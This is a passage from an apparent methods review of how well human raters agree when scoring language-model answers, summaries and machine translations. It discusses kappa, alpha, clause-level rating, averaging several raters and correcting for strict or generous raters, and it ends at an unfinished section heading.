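In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, the study with barely 50 percent agreement, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained small language models on Facebook posts that falsely reported more than 180 arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. They trained other copies on corrected posts or on neutral text. They then asked the models for summaries, interpretations, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Two people labeled all 240 responses, each in a different random order and without knowing how the researchers had trained the model.

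| What the raters judged | Same label | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the response was responsive | 126 of 240 (52.5%) | 0.122 |
| Whether it overstated anyone's legal status | 218 of 240 (90.8%) | 0.558 |
| Whether it based a recommendation on an unsupported premise | 234 of 240 (97.5%) | 0.675 |
| Whether it asserted that people were arrested for arson | 240 of 240 (100%) | 1.000 |

The same two people read the same responses throughout, so careless raters or unusually confusing texts can't explain the gap between the first row and the last. Length can't explain it either, because the responses were at most 160 tokens, or roughly 120 words. The low kappa isn't due to a rare label, since the published figures imply that the raters would have agreed on responsiveness about 46 percent of the time by chance. Their actual agreement was only slightly higher.

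Such a disagreement could arise over one of the prompts, a request for a two- or three-sentence news brief about a police update on the bushfires. The real update reported legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. One model replied with a single sentence about the number of fires in the state rising to 1,366. It had the right date, place and tone for a news brief but didn't mention the police. Another model wrote about people rescued from their homes. A rater could accept both responses as short news items about the bushfires, or reject both because they left out the contents of the police update.

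The raters also had a clear rule for arrests, but the paper gives no comparable rule for responsiveness. An arrest counted only if the response asserted it, which excluded denials, passing mentions and quotations that the response did not endorse. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the vague question put to raters rather than from the responses, and a better definition might have helped, as clearer instructions did for Nakamura and colleagues.

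Because agreement was low, Tian and Rizoiu sensibly did not report results for responsive answers alone. They would have kept quite different responses depending on which of the two raters they followed.

### Marks on off-prompt passages

Dou and colleagues collected more detailed judgments from crowd workers, though of much older models. Ten workers, all of whom had passed a long training test, marked each of about 1,300 news paragraphs. Each paragraph was 80 to 145 tokens long (here, words and punctuation marks) and came from a version of GPT-2, Grover or GPT-3, or from the original article. Workers highlighted the smallest passage that contained a problem and gave it one of ten labels. They used "off-prompt" both for text unrelated to the opening sentence and for text that contradicted it, such as a report of a shrinking economy after a headline about record growth.

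Dou and colleagues reported two measures of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha for individual tokens and a measure they call "Two Agree". "Two Agree" is the share of tokens marked with a given type by at least one worker that were marked with that type by at least two.

| Type of error | Alpha | Two Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Off-prompt | 0.71 | 61% |
| Incoherent | 0.73 | 49% |
| Bad math | 0.99 | 30% |
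| Encyclopedic (a fact the worker knew to be wrong) | 0.98 | 12% |

Of the study's eight types of error, workers agreed least about off-prompt text when agreement was measured by alpha, and most when it was measured by Two Agree.

Dou and colleagues explain that alpha can be deceptively high for rare errors, because workers left 99 percent of tokens unmarked for bad math. That explanation would fit raw agreement, but a rare label normally lowers alpha. Suppose at least one worker marked 1 percent of tokens for bad math, and at least two marked 30 percent of those. Even if all ten workers had marked all of that 30 percent, alpha across the whole dataset would be only about 0.81.

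The 0.99 probably comes from how the researchers combined their results. To save computing time, they calculated alpha for each paragraph separately and averaged the values. Most paragraphs contain no arithmetic to mark. If those counted as perfect agreement, they would pull the average close to 1 even if workers disagreed about the rest. Off-prompt marks were much more common, so fewer paragraphs would have counted as perfect agreement because nobody marked anything. If this explanation is right, the alphas partly reflect how rare each error was, and they are weak evidence that irrelevance is unusually hard to judge.

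Two Agree avoids the problem by excluding tokens that nobody marked, but it is a lenient test with ten workers. If each worker independently had a 20 percent chance of marking an off-prompt token, 70 percent of the marked tokens would still have at least two marks. The 61 percent in the table could therefore occur even if most workers missed, or chose not to mark, most of the off-prompt text.

When one of the ten workers marked a token as off-prompt, at least one of the other nine had done the same 88 percent of the time. But each worker marked only 31 percent of the tokens that at least one of the other nine had marked. Some of this gap may be real disagreement about where drift begins and ends, but some is probably oversight, since the researchers found in early trials that each worker had only a low to moderate chance of noticing any particular error.

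Raters' marks were sometimes nearly unanimous. In one published example, almost all ten workers highlighted the same off-prompt section of a paragraph, while only some marked its lapses in common sense. Raters seem to agree easily about a blatant change of subject, even when they would disagree about a gradual one.

### When nothing in the response is relevant

If partial relevance divides raters, they should agree more about completely irrelevant replies. Subasic and colleagues included such replies in their dataset, UPHELD, as a check on their raters. Five people rated every reply on how well it matched the scriptwriter's reply in content and style, and on whether it was reasonable. Most replies came from ordinary language models, but the researchers added a "random completion" and a GPT-4o rewording of the scriptwriter's reply.

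Raters gave the rewordings the highest marks and the random replies the lowest. They also agreed most on these two groups, and about equally well on all the ordinary models. The average kappa across the dataset was 0.33. The researchers do not explain how they chose the random replies, but some of the examples in the paper look like lines from unrelated conversations. In one, a user says that a career in film sounds fun but hard, and the reply is "can't you just call her and ask?" The rater whose scores appear with the example gave this reply the lowest mark on all three scales.

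This is the most direct support for the idea that agreement between raters recovers when nothing in the answer is relevant, but it has limits. The discussion of agreement gives no figures for the random and reworded replies, so the size of the difference is unclear. Two of the three scales measured similarity to another reply, not whether the model had answered the user. A line from a stranger's conversation is also an extreme case, because current models seldom produce anything like it but often add background that nobody requested.

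In trial runs for UPHELD, raters struggled to decide consistently which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. They found it more natural to say whether a reply made sense at all, so the final version asked only that.

Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, found that people agree more readily about bad responses than good ones. They wrote 90 prompts about Korean culture and society, collected responses from 31 models, and had two people score each response from 1 to 5. Although the raters had a reference answer and a scoring guide for every prompt, they gave the same score only 52.2 percent of the time and were at least two points apart on 17.1 percent of responses. Agreement was highest for responses with a score of 1 and fell steadily as the score rose to 5.

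How often raters used each score could explain the high agreement on 1s better than the fact that 1 is the lowest possible score, since 5 is the highest possible score and had the lowest agreement of all. If a third of all scores were 1s and a tenth were 5s, two people scoring at random at those rates would match on 33 percent of the 1s and only 10 percent of the 5s. The comparison does not correct for these chance matches.

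The Korean responses were also bad in ways that had little to do with relevance. Some switched to English or other scripts mid-sentence, and others were refusals or unfinished. Son and colleagues say that people notice these faults easily. Low-scoring responses tended to be slightly shorter too, so length could have contributed to the difference. The study is good evidence that raters recognize obvious failures, but much weaker evidence about irrelevance.

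Raters can disagree even about a completely irrelevant answer. Three raters might all give an accurate history of gold rush bakers the lowest score for helpfulness but disagree about its correctness. One could give it full marks because every statement is true, while another, following the HelpSteer2 guidelines, could give it none because it is irrelevant. Similarly, one GPT-2 paragraph in the news study was off-prompt or incoherent throughout, and workers who agreed that it was worthless might still have chosen different labels for it. Raters can also disagree about a refusal, which contains no answer, because some will approve of it if they think the request was dangerous.

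### Why agreement may be lowest in the middle

A simple model shows how partial relevance could produce the most disagreement. Suppose each rater calls a response off-topic when the irrelevant share of the text exceeds a personal limit. If *q* is the proportion of raters whose limit the response exceeds, the chance that two randomly chosen raters disagree has the same form as for missed errors:

*2 × q × (1 − q)*

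The table compares two groups of raters. In the first, raters' limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent of the text, and in the second, stricter group, they are spread evenly from 0 to 40 percent.

| Irrelevant share of the response | Disagreement when limits run from 0 to 100% | Disagreement when limits run from 0 to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% | 38% |
| 20% | 32% | 50% |
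| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 32% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Strict raters all agree with one another about responses that are entirely relevant or entirely irrelevant, and so do more tolerant raters. Between those extremes, the share of irrelevant material that causes the most disagreement depends on how tolerant the raters are. Among strict raters, disagreement is highest when one-fifth of the response is irrelevant, and there is none when half is. "Partly off-topic" is therefore too broad a category for predicting agreement unless the researcher also knows something about the raters.

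In the model, raters can measure the irrelevant share of an answer, and they all see the same text as irrelevant. Both assumptions probably understate the disagreement over gradual drift. The model also leaves out where the correct answer appears, which could matter a great deal because a user can stop reading after a correct opening but has to search for a correct answer in the last paragraph.

None of the studies above varied only the amount of irrelevant text. A researcher could do this by starting with a good 300-word answer and replacing the last 10, 20, 50 or 80 percent, or all of it, with the same amount of accurate text on another subject. Another set of versions could put the relevant part at the end. As in a test of length, each rater should see only one version of each answer. The researcher should report the spread of scores for each version rather than an ICC or kappa, since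 the wholly irrelevant responses would all be about equally bad.

If this idea is right, raters' scores should vary most for answers that are only partly off-topic. If the scores instead vary more as the share of irrelevant text grows, then the off-topic text itself would be causing the disagreement. The replies in UPHELD make that second outcome less likely but don't rule it out.

### Relevance judgments in document search

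People who evaluate search engines have dealt with disagreement about relevance for decades. In Voorhees (2000), *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, three people independently judged whether documents were relevant to each of 49 search topics. For each pair of judges, Voorhees divided the number of documents both called relevant by the number at least one called relevant. This overlap was between 0.42 and 0.49. If two judges each called 100 documents relevant, an overlap of 0.45 would mean they had only about 62 in common.

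Voorhees then ranked the search systems using different people's judgments. The rankings were very similar, with a Kendall correlation of about 0.94. Ignoring ties, this means that around 97 of every 100 pairs of systems kept the same order whoever judged the documents. A strict judge lowers the score of every system, and an odd decision about one document has little effect on an average over 49 topics.

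Language-model evaluations may be just as stable when raters' disagreements don't depend on which model wrote the response. Drift may break that condition, because some models add background much more often than others. Suppose one model gives brief answers that are occasionally incomplete, and another gives complete answers followed by several unrequested paragraphs. Raters like Rosa would rank the second model higher on nearly every prompt, and raters like Beth would rank it lower. Adding more prompts would make each group's ranking more certain but wouldn't bring the two rankings closer together.

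## What changes when raters judge smaller pieces

Rosa gave the sourdough response a 5 and Beth gave it a 2, yet they might agree about nearly every sentence in it. In piece-by-piece rating, people judge each sentence or clause separately, and a formula combines their judgments into a score. Two studies have compared this method with rating the whole text. In both, raters' judgments of accuracy were closer together when they worked piece by piece. Only one study also covered relevance, and it found that agreement on relevance fell sharply with piece-by-piece rating.

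### From clauses to a score

The researcher first splits the response into pieces, for example by cutting sentences at punctuation marks and conjunctions. Each rater then answers yes or no for every piece, such as whether it is accurate. The score is the average of these answers, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0:

*score = 100 × (pieces judged accurate / all pieces)*

Suppose two raters judge a 20-clause answer clause by clause, with each accepted clause worth 5 points. Rater A accepts 17 clauses, for a score of 85, and rater B disagrees with A on two clauses. Their scores can differ by at most 10 points. If B rejects two clauses that A accepted, B's score is 75. If each rejects one clause that the other accepts, both scores are 85 even though the raters disagree on two clauses.

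Judging every clause also makes it harder to skip the second half of a long response, and the formula stops raters from weighing good and bad parts differently. The ten-part response described earlier could get anything from a 1 to a 5 when rated as a whole, but it gets 60 from all raters who agree about its parts. Some of the improvement in agreement therefore comes from the researcher's choice of formula, not from more careful reading.

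### Summaries of stories and biomedical papers

The best-known test of the method is *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), in which people checked 120 summaries, averaging a little over 200 words, against the original science fiction stories or biomedical papers. People wrote some of the summaries, and language models that are now old wrote the rest. Three raters scored each summary as a whole, and three judged it clause by clause. The table shows the average standard deviation of the three scores for a summary, on a 100-point scale.

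| Summaries | Rated as a whole | Rated by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with copying limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The last row covers summaries by models that the researchers had prevented from copying six words in a row from the paper. Judging clauses helped only about half as much for these summaries, perhaps because a copied clause is easy to verify.

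The ratings being compared differed in more than the size of the pieces. For the stories, the whole-summary scores came from an earlier project, whose raters had helped to create the dataset and used a scale from 1 to 100. Krishna and colleagues hired other freelancers to judge the clauses. They also used separate groups for the biomedical papers, to prevent one task from influencing the other. The group that rated whole summaries of these papers used a scale from 0 to 5, on which one step equals 20 points out of 100. If two raters give a 4 and the third gives a 3, the standard deviation is between 9 and 12 points, depending on the formula, so the coarse scale may account for much of the reported 11.8.

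### What a smaller spread proves

Averaging many yes-or-no answers produces similar scores even when raters agree only by chance. If three people each accepted 90 percent of clauses at random, their scores for 20-clause summaries would have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points, almost the same as the 6.8 for the stories.

The three raters in the study largely agreed on which clauses were wrong. They gave the same verdict on 82 percent of the story clauses and 74 percent of the biomedical ones, and Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.74 and 0.53 respectively. This doesn't show that their scores separated good summaries from bad ones more reliably than whole-summary ratings did.

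Reliability also depends on how much the summaries truly differ in quality. Suppose the true quality of the story summaries has a standard deviation of 20 points on the whole-summary scale. With a rater spread of 18.5 points, reliability is 20² / (20² + 18.5²), or 0.54. If the true differences stay the same when the spread falls to 6.8, reliability rises to 0.90. But if clause scores shrink the true differences in the same proportion, to about 7.4 points, reliability is still 0.54.

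There is some evidence that the clause scores preserved real differences between summaries. Krishna and colleagues repeatedly resampled the raters and recalculated how closely their scores correlated with those of automatic metrics. For the biomedical papers, the uncertainty in these correlations averaged 0.15 with clause scores and 0.35 with whole-summary scores. Compressing the range of scores would not change a correlation, so the clause scores seem to have been more reliable. The improvement could still be partly due to the different raters.

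The two methods also gave matching rankings of the summaries' sources, both for the stories and for the biomedical papers with copying limited. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because each comparison had only three sources, one of them human, and two random rankings of three sources match one time in six.

### Judging only some of the clauses

Piece-by-piece rating takes more work, although the time per clause falls as raters get to know the text. In a separate test with the stories, raters took a median of 116 seconds per clause for the first five clauses and 41 seconds per clause overall. Nearly all the raters who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the entire source first, so having each person judge half the clauses would probably save less than half the time.

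Krishna and colleagues simulated this shortcut by randomly dropping half of each rater's judgments. Scores from the remaining half ranked the summaries much as the full set did, with a Kendall correlation between 0.78 and 0.89 (the paper's abstract gives only the higher figure).

These correlations are inflated because both sets of scores include some of the same judgments. Each rater also kept a different random half of the clauses, so three raters together would cover about seven-eighths of them. If every clause in every summary were equally likely to be wrong, and the raters agreed on every clause, the correlation would still be about 0.67.

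When raters judged 30 percent or less of each biomedical summary instead of the whole summary, the spread between their scores rose by 30 to 40 percent.

The biggest risk of judging only some of the clauses is missing a rare error. If one clause in 20 is wrong, a person who judges a random half of them has a 50 percent chance of not seeing it. Krishna and colleagues say this mattered little for their summaries, which contained many errors. It matters more for models that make few mistakes.

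### Physicians rating answers to patients

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger design and had the same people use both methods on the same responses. The study took 100 questions that patients had asked on a health app and collected three answers to each, one from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated the 300 answers, three per answer. They rated each answer as a whole and, at a different time, up to six of its sentences, each highlighted within the full text.

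The table shows Randolph's kappa, which ignores how often raters use each label. The last column combines the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, as relevant if any sentence was relevant, and as communicating risks if any sentence did so.

| Quality | Whole answer | By sentence | Sentences combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
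| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge correctness sentence by sentence and relevance over the whole answer. Their advice on relevance is sound, but the evidence on correctness is weaker than the kappas suggest, because the physicians called nearly every sentence correct. The next table shows the share of matching verdicts implied by the first two columns of kappas, alongside the share expected by chance, which is estimated from the average scores.

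| Verdict | Matching pairs of physicians | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, whole answer | 83% | 78% |
| Correctness, by sentence | 93% | 94% |
| Relevance, whole answer | 81% | 75% |
| Relevance, by sentence | 55% | 60% |

The estimates are rough because they assume that the average scores equal the share of favorable verdicts and that nobody chose "neutral". Any neutral verdicts would lower the estimates of chance agreement. Even so, agreement on correct sentences may be high mostly because the physicians rarely found an error. They agreed on relevance for barely half the sentences, which is a practical problem regardless of how much of that agreement was due to chance.

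The physicians rated six of the answers a second time at the end of the study. On relevance, they repeated their earlier verdict 86 percent of the time for whole answers but only 64 percent of the time for sentences. On correctness, the figures were 97 and 86 percent. With so few answers, these differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that splitting an answer makes a rater more consistent on relevance or correctness. On risks, self-agreement was higher for sentences, at 67 percent compared with 47 percent for whole answers.

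The physicians took 239 seconds to rate an answer as a whole and 460 seconds to rate it sentence by sentence. They found the sentence ratings harder and more mentally demanding, but less frustrating. Bologna and colleagues suggest rating only three sentences, which would roughly halve the time, and report that scores from three sentences had a rank correlation above 0.8 with scores from all six. But as in the study of summaries, the two sets of scores overlap, so a correlation of about 0.7 would arise even if the sentences within an answer were no more alike than sentences from different answers. The time saving is also uncertain, because physicians would still have to read the whole answer to judge three sentences in context.

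Unlike in the study of summaries, the rating method changed the ranking. Physician-written answers, which were the shortest, had the lowest average correctness when rated as a whole (0.78, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama) but the highest when rated by sentence (0.99, compared with 0.98 and 0.93). Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for quality when they judged whole answers, and that rating one sentence at a time removed this bias. The raters may instead have marked down short answers for leaving something out, which sentence ratings would not reveal. The scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

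### When a sentence depends on its neighbors

A rater can often check a fact by comparing one sentence with a reference source, but relevance depends on the question and on how the rest of the answer uses the sentence. One patient in the study asked whether the acne drug Accutane is like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby. In one sentence of the answer, the physician explains that the drug is for severe acne that other treatments haven't cleared up. One rater could reasonably call this useful background to the first question, while another could object that the patient hadn't asked what the drug was for. If they were rating the whole answer, they would hardly need to consider whether that sentence was relevant.

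Raters who judge isolated sentences can also agree because they all lack the context needed to see an error. In Castilho's (2021) *Towards Document-Level Human MT Evaluation*, eight professional translators rated machine translations from English into Brazilian Portuguese, seeing some sentences alone in random order and others with the full text. In a speech by Michelle Obama, the software translated "Thank you so much" as "Muito obrigado", the form a man would use. All the translators who saw the sentence alone gave it full marks. Those who saw the speech could tell that the speaker was a woman, and found the mistake.

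This kind of shared oversight raises agreement but lowers validity, and it can hide real differences between systems. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), raters judging how well translations preserved meaning significantly preferred human translations when they read whole documents, but had no significant preference when they read single sentences in random order. The machine had translated the name of a festival in two different ways, which is hard to notice when reading one sentence at a time.

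A better option is to show raters the full text and ask them to judge each sentence. In Castilho's study, agreement (alpha) on how well the translation preserved the meaning was about the same for sentences in context (0.51 and 0.36 in two sets of texts) as for isolated sentences (0.50 and 0.38). It was much lower when translators gave one score to the whole document (0.28 and 0.18). But reading the context takes time. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) found that raters could take up to 68 percent longer per segment when shown the entire document.

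Seeing the full answer is not enough to make raters agree on relevance, since the physicians saw it too. A sentence is also not always a good unit to judge. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), two people classified the evaluative language in the same sentence differently because one had judged its first clause and the other its second. Krishna and colleagues split their summaries into clauses because the sentences contained too much information.

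The size of the piece can also depend on the kind of error being judged. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) used parts of sentences for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, whole sentences for factual errors, and the entire response for missing information. Pairs of raters agreed on 83 percent of the parts of sentences, 92 percent of the whole sentences and 85 percent of the entire responses, although they rarely marked exactly the same boundaries. These percentages include chance agreement, so they don't show that factual errors were the easiest to judge.

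### Why splitting does little for drift

Rosa, Imran and Beth disagree mainly about how much the irrelevant part of the sourdough response matters, but averaging the scores for each piece fixes how much it counts, whatever they think. Only about 15 percent of the response answers the question, so its average relevance score would be roughly 15 out of 100, which is close to Beth's view but far from Rosa's. The three raters' averages would be similar even though they would still disagree about the response.

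Raters may disagree about which pieces are irrelevant when a response drifts off topic gradually. A rater who compares each sentence only with the one before it may never find the point where the response stops addressing the question.

Irrelevant text can even raise the score for accuracy. If one clause in a five-clause answer is wrong, the answer scores 80. Adding 15 accurate clauses about flour and rye bread raises the score to 95, although the mistake is still there and the user has more to read.

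Splitting a response that is irrelevant throughout adds work but almost no information. Raters for *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers with marked errors, highlighted such responses in full because no shorter passage represented the failure.

### Pieces that matter more, and pieces that are missing

A plain average gives the warning about pink streaks the same weight as the protein content of rye flour. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. They had a language model remove or falsify the most important fact in answers to 6,733 questions. One altered answer about Geronimo's tribe leaves out the Apache but still correctly describes him as a warrior and spiritual leader. Another language model then checked each claim. Falsifying the key fact lowered the usual accuracy score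 by only about 5 to 7 percent, and removing it made almost no difference.

The obvious remedy is to give important pieces more weight, but raters may disagree about what is important. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VetScore*, had three veterinary experts judge each of 4,068 claims from answers to veterinary questions. Alpha was 0.623 for whether the cited excerpts supported a claim, but only 0.467 for how much harm the claim could do if it was wrong, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their formula gives each claim a weight based on its harm rating, *h*:

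*weight = h^2.426*

*score = 100 × (total weight of supported claims / total weight of all claims)*

A claim with a harm rating of 5 counts about 50 times as much as one with a rating of 1. Suppose two raters agree that 19 of an answer's 20 claims are supported and harmless, and that the other is unsupported. With equal weights, both would give the answer 95. If one rates the unsupported claim's potential harm as 3 and the other rates it as 5, their weighted scores are 57 and 28, even though they agree on which claims are supported. Kartáč and colleagues don't score answers separately for each rater, but the example shows how weights can bring back disagreement that splitting the answer into claims had removed.

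Raters who mark errors carefully can still disagree about which answer is better. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (Sachdeva, Song and colleagues, 2024), experts marked and explained the errors in pairs of answers and chose the better answer in each pair. Where several experts judged the same pairs, alpha for their choices averaged only 0.36, ranging from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law.

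Omissions are even harder to judge, because a missing warning is not in any of the pieces. Sachdeva and colleagues had experts mark passages that lacked necessary detail, such as an explanation of copyright that didn't mention how much it covered. This works when the answer contains a passage on the right subject. If the sourdough response never mentioned mould, raters would have to decide for themselves that it should have, and then choose a sentence to mark. The physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study faced a similar problem when they judged whether answers communicated risks, and they agreed poorly with one another under both methods.

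Raters can check for omissions by answering yes-or-no questions if they have a list of the facts a good answer needs. Wanner and colleagues label each fact on such a list as vital or merely good to have, and flag any response that lacks a vital one. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds its list from outside sources and gives more weight to the more important facts. Raters should find it fairly easy to agree on whether a response mentions a given fact. They may still disagree about whether the fact belongs on the list, but the people running the project can settle that once for each question, before rating begins.

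## How averaging raters stands in for a missing correct score

A checklist can settle whether the sourdough response mentions mould, but it can't supply a correct helpfulness score for the whole response, so researchers usually average several raters' scores instead. Rosa, Imran and Beth gave the response a 5, a 3 and a 2, so its average is 3.3.

"Calibrating" ratings can mean two things. One is treating the average as a reference and measuring how close a single rater or an automatic judge comes to it, which assumes that the group is right on average. The other is correcting for each rater's habitual severity, so that a 2 from a strict rater counts the same as a 3 from a generous one. This puts raters on a common scale but can't show whether the strict or the generous ones are closer to the truth.

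### Why an average is steadier than one score

Suppose each score equals the response's quality plus an error, where quality means the average score that the whole pool of possible raters would give. The errors average zero and have a variance of *σ²*. If they are independent, the variance of the sum of *k* errors is *kσ²*. Dividing the sum by *k* to get an average divides its variance by *k²*, which leaves *σ²/k*. The standard error, or typical distance between the average and the quality, is the square root of that:

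*standard error = σ / √k*

Averaging the scores of four raters halves the random error of a single rater's score, and it takes sixteen raters to halve it again. Averaging does not reduce the effect of mistakes and preferences that all the raters share, because these affect every score.

The same formula gives the number of raters a project needs:

*k = (σ / desired standard error)²*

Suppose raters' scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points for short answers and 1.2 points for long ones. For a standard error of 0.3 in the average score, a short answer needs (0.6/0.3)², or 4 raters, and a long answer needs (1.2/0.3)², or 16. Doubling the spread quadruples the number of raters needed. If half the answers were long, giving every answer 10 raters would use the same total number of ratings, but the standard errors would be 0.19 for short answers and 0.38 for long ones. The evidence that raters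 disagree this much more on long answers is mixed, so a project should measure the spread in a pilot before paying for 16 raters.

Even with a standard error of 0.3, an average is fairly imprecise, because its 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.6 points either side. If different people rate two answers, the averages must differ by more than about 0.8 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The three sourdough scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, so the standard error of their average is about 0.9.

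### How reliable the average is

The standard error describes the score of one response. ICC(*k*) is the reliability of *k*-rater averages across a whole set of responses. If *V* is the response variance and *R* is the rater variance, the single-rater figure is *V / (V + R)*. Averaging divides the rater variance by *k* and leaves the response variance alone:

*ICC(k) = V / (V + R/k)*

The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910, gives the same result from the single-rater figure:

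*ICC(k) = k × ICC(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1))*

| One rater | Three raters | Five raters | Ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The first few raters improve reliability the most. In the top row, adding two raters raises it by 0.26, but going from five raters to ten raises it by only 0.13.

If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.8 for both the short and the long answers in the example, one rater's reliability is 0.64 for short answers and 0.31 for long ones. Averaging four raters' scores on the long answers raises the reliability to 0.64, the same as one rater's score on the short answers.

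Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the Spearman-Brown formula against new data, though for a much simpler task than rating model responses. They used WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs. Thirteen people had rated how similar the words in each pair were, from 1 to 10, and researchers who use the dataset rely on the averages. Wong and Paritosh repeated the exercise twice on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, with 13 new ratings per pair each time. Single ratings from the two rounds had an alpha of 0.574, while the 13-rater averages had an alpha of 0.940, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts from the single-rater figure.

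When Wong and Paritosh estimated single-rater reliability from only two ratings per word pair, the formula's predictions still stayed close to the measured values for up to 13 raters. A pilot with two raters per response may therefore be enough to plan a larger project, if it covers a few hundred responses.

They recommend reporting both figures because each measures something different. The single-rater figure shows how well the guidelines and training work, since it reflects how closely another person's scores would match. The figure for the average shows how far anyone can trust the published scores. If a paper gave only the 0.574, readers would think the WordSim averages were much less dependable than they are. Readers also need the single-rater figure to see how often two people disagreed, because a project with vague guidelines can reach a figure as high as 0.940 by hiring more raters.

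Readers can often use the Spearman-Brown formula to calculate the reliability of averaged ratings from single-rater agreement. In the study of escalating delusions, a single-rater ICC of 0.51 implies 0.81 for the average of four raters, which matches the reported figure. Wong and Paritosh note that quadratic weighted kappa is equivalent to an ICC, so the formula should also work roughly for HelpSteer2. Its first ratings had a kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness and 0.169 for coherence, which implies about 0.72 and 0.38 for the average of three raters. Averaging would have made the helpfulness scores usable for many purposes, but three raters were too few to reliably tell apart responses that were nearly all coherent.

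The formula applies only to averages. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes on yes-or-no labels, so a project that uses majority votes would have to repeat the rating or estimate reliability by resampling its existing labels.

### Correcting for strict and generous raters

The usual correction for severity is a z-score, the number of standard deviations between a score and the rater's own average:

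*z = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation*

Suppose one rater's scores have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another's have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. A 3 from the first rater and a 5 from the second are two points apart, but each is one standard deviation above that rater's mean, so both have a z-score of 1.

*ELQA* (2022) converted 1-to-5 ratings of answers to questions about English into z-scores. Each rater saw five answers to a question, three from automatic systems and two from people on a website. Because all the raters scored the same mix of sources, a difference between their averages is likely to reflect how severely they rate, which z-scores correct for.

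When raters score different material, converting their scores to z-scores can remove real differences in quality. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, gives an example in which a rater scores four translations from 0 to 100. If the scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75, a translation with a 50 has a z-score of 0. If they are 0, 25, 50 and 75, the translation with a 50 has a z-score of 0.39, and if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100, it has −0.39. The rater may have been equally strict each time but seen better or worse translations. Similarly, a rater who happened to receive mostly weak model responses would look severe, and z-scores would raise the standing of responses that deserved low scores.

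Z-scores also can't reconcile raters who rank the responses differently, and a mean based on a handful of scores is unreliable. A rater who gives every response a 4 has a standard deviation of zero, so their z-scores are undefined. Z-scores discard the original scale, so a project can't use them to check whether responses reach a fixed standard such as 4 out of 5.

### How translation researchers used the correction

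At WMT, a yearly conference that ranks machine-translation systems, a change in how organizers assigned work to raters undermined the standardizing of their scores. According to Knowles, raters first tried scoring translations from 0 to 100 in 2016. In 2017 the organizers made this the main method and standardized each rater's scores. In 2018 a standard task contained 100 translations, with the same proportion from every system, so a strict rater affected all the systems about equally.

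In 2019 the organizers began showing raters whole documents, which helps them notice errors that depend on context. They drew documents, each translated by a single system, at random from a pool. They no longer tried to include every system in every task, so a rater could see translations from mostly strong or mostly weak systems. Some of the data lacked identifiers for individual raters, so the calculation standardized each batch of work as if a different person had done it.

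Knowles recalculated rankings from 2018 to 2020, ran simulations with the real scores, and found that an unusually good or bad system could change how the others ranked. That should not happen if z-scores remove only differences in raters' severity, because adding a system does not change the quality of the others.

Correcting for differences between raters is safer when they have scored some of the same material. In 2022 WMT had several raters score shared sets of translations, called calibration sets. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, found that raters used the 0-to-100 scale very differently even on these sets. The translations can't explain these differences, so a researcher can use them to correct the raters' other scores. For example, if Beth averages 0.8 points below another rater on 25 shared responses, adding 0.8 to her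 other scores would put them on that rater's scale. If the gap varies between responses with a standard deviation of 1, the correction has a standard error of 0.2.

It is better still to assign the work so that little correction is needed. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments from professional translators. They simulated many small studies from these ratings and calculated how often every significant difference between systems in one study had the same direction in another. For English to German, having the same rater judge every system's translation of a document roughly doubled this rate compared with unrestricted assignment.

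Riley and colleagues also compared z-scores with uncorrected scores and two simpler corrections. Z-scores gave the most stable rankings. They helped more when raters judged different systems or a few raters did most of the work, but the gain was often small when the same rater judged every system's version, so the researchers recommend z-scores only weakly. For language models, using the same rater for every version means having each rater score every model's response to a prompt.

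Z-scores remain common in translation research. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) uses them to compare systems, following Riley and colleagues. *SSA-COMET* (2025), an automatic quality measure for translation involving African languages, was trained on scores that its developers standardized for each evaluator and then rescaled to between 0 and 1.

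### Estimating severity and quality together

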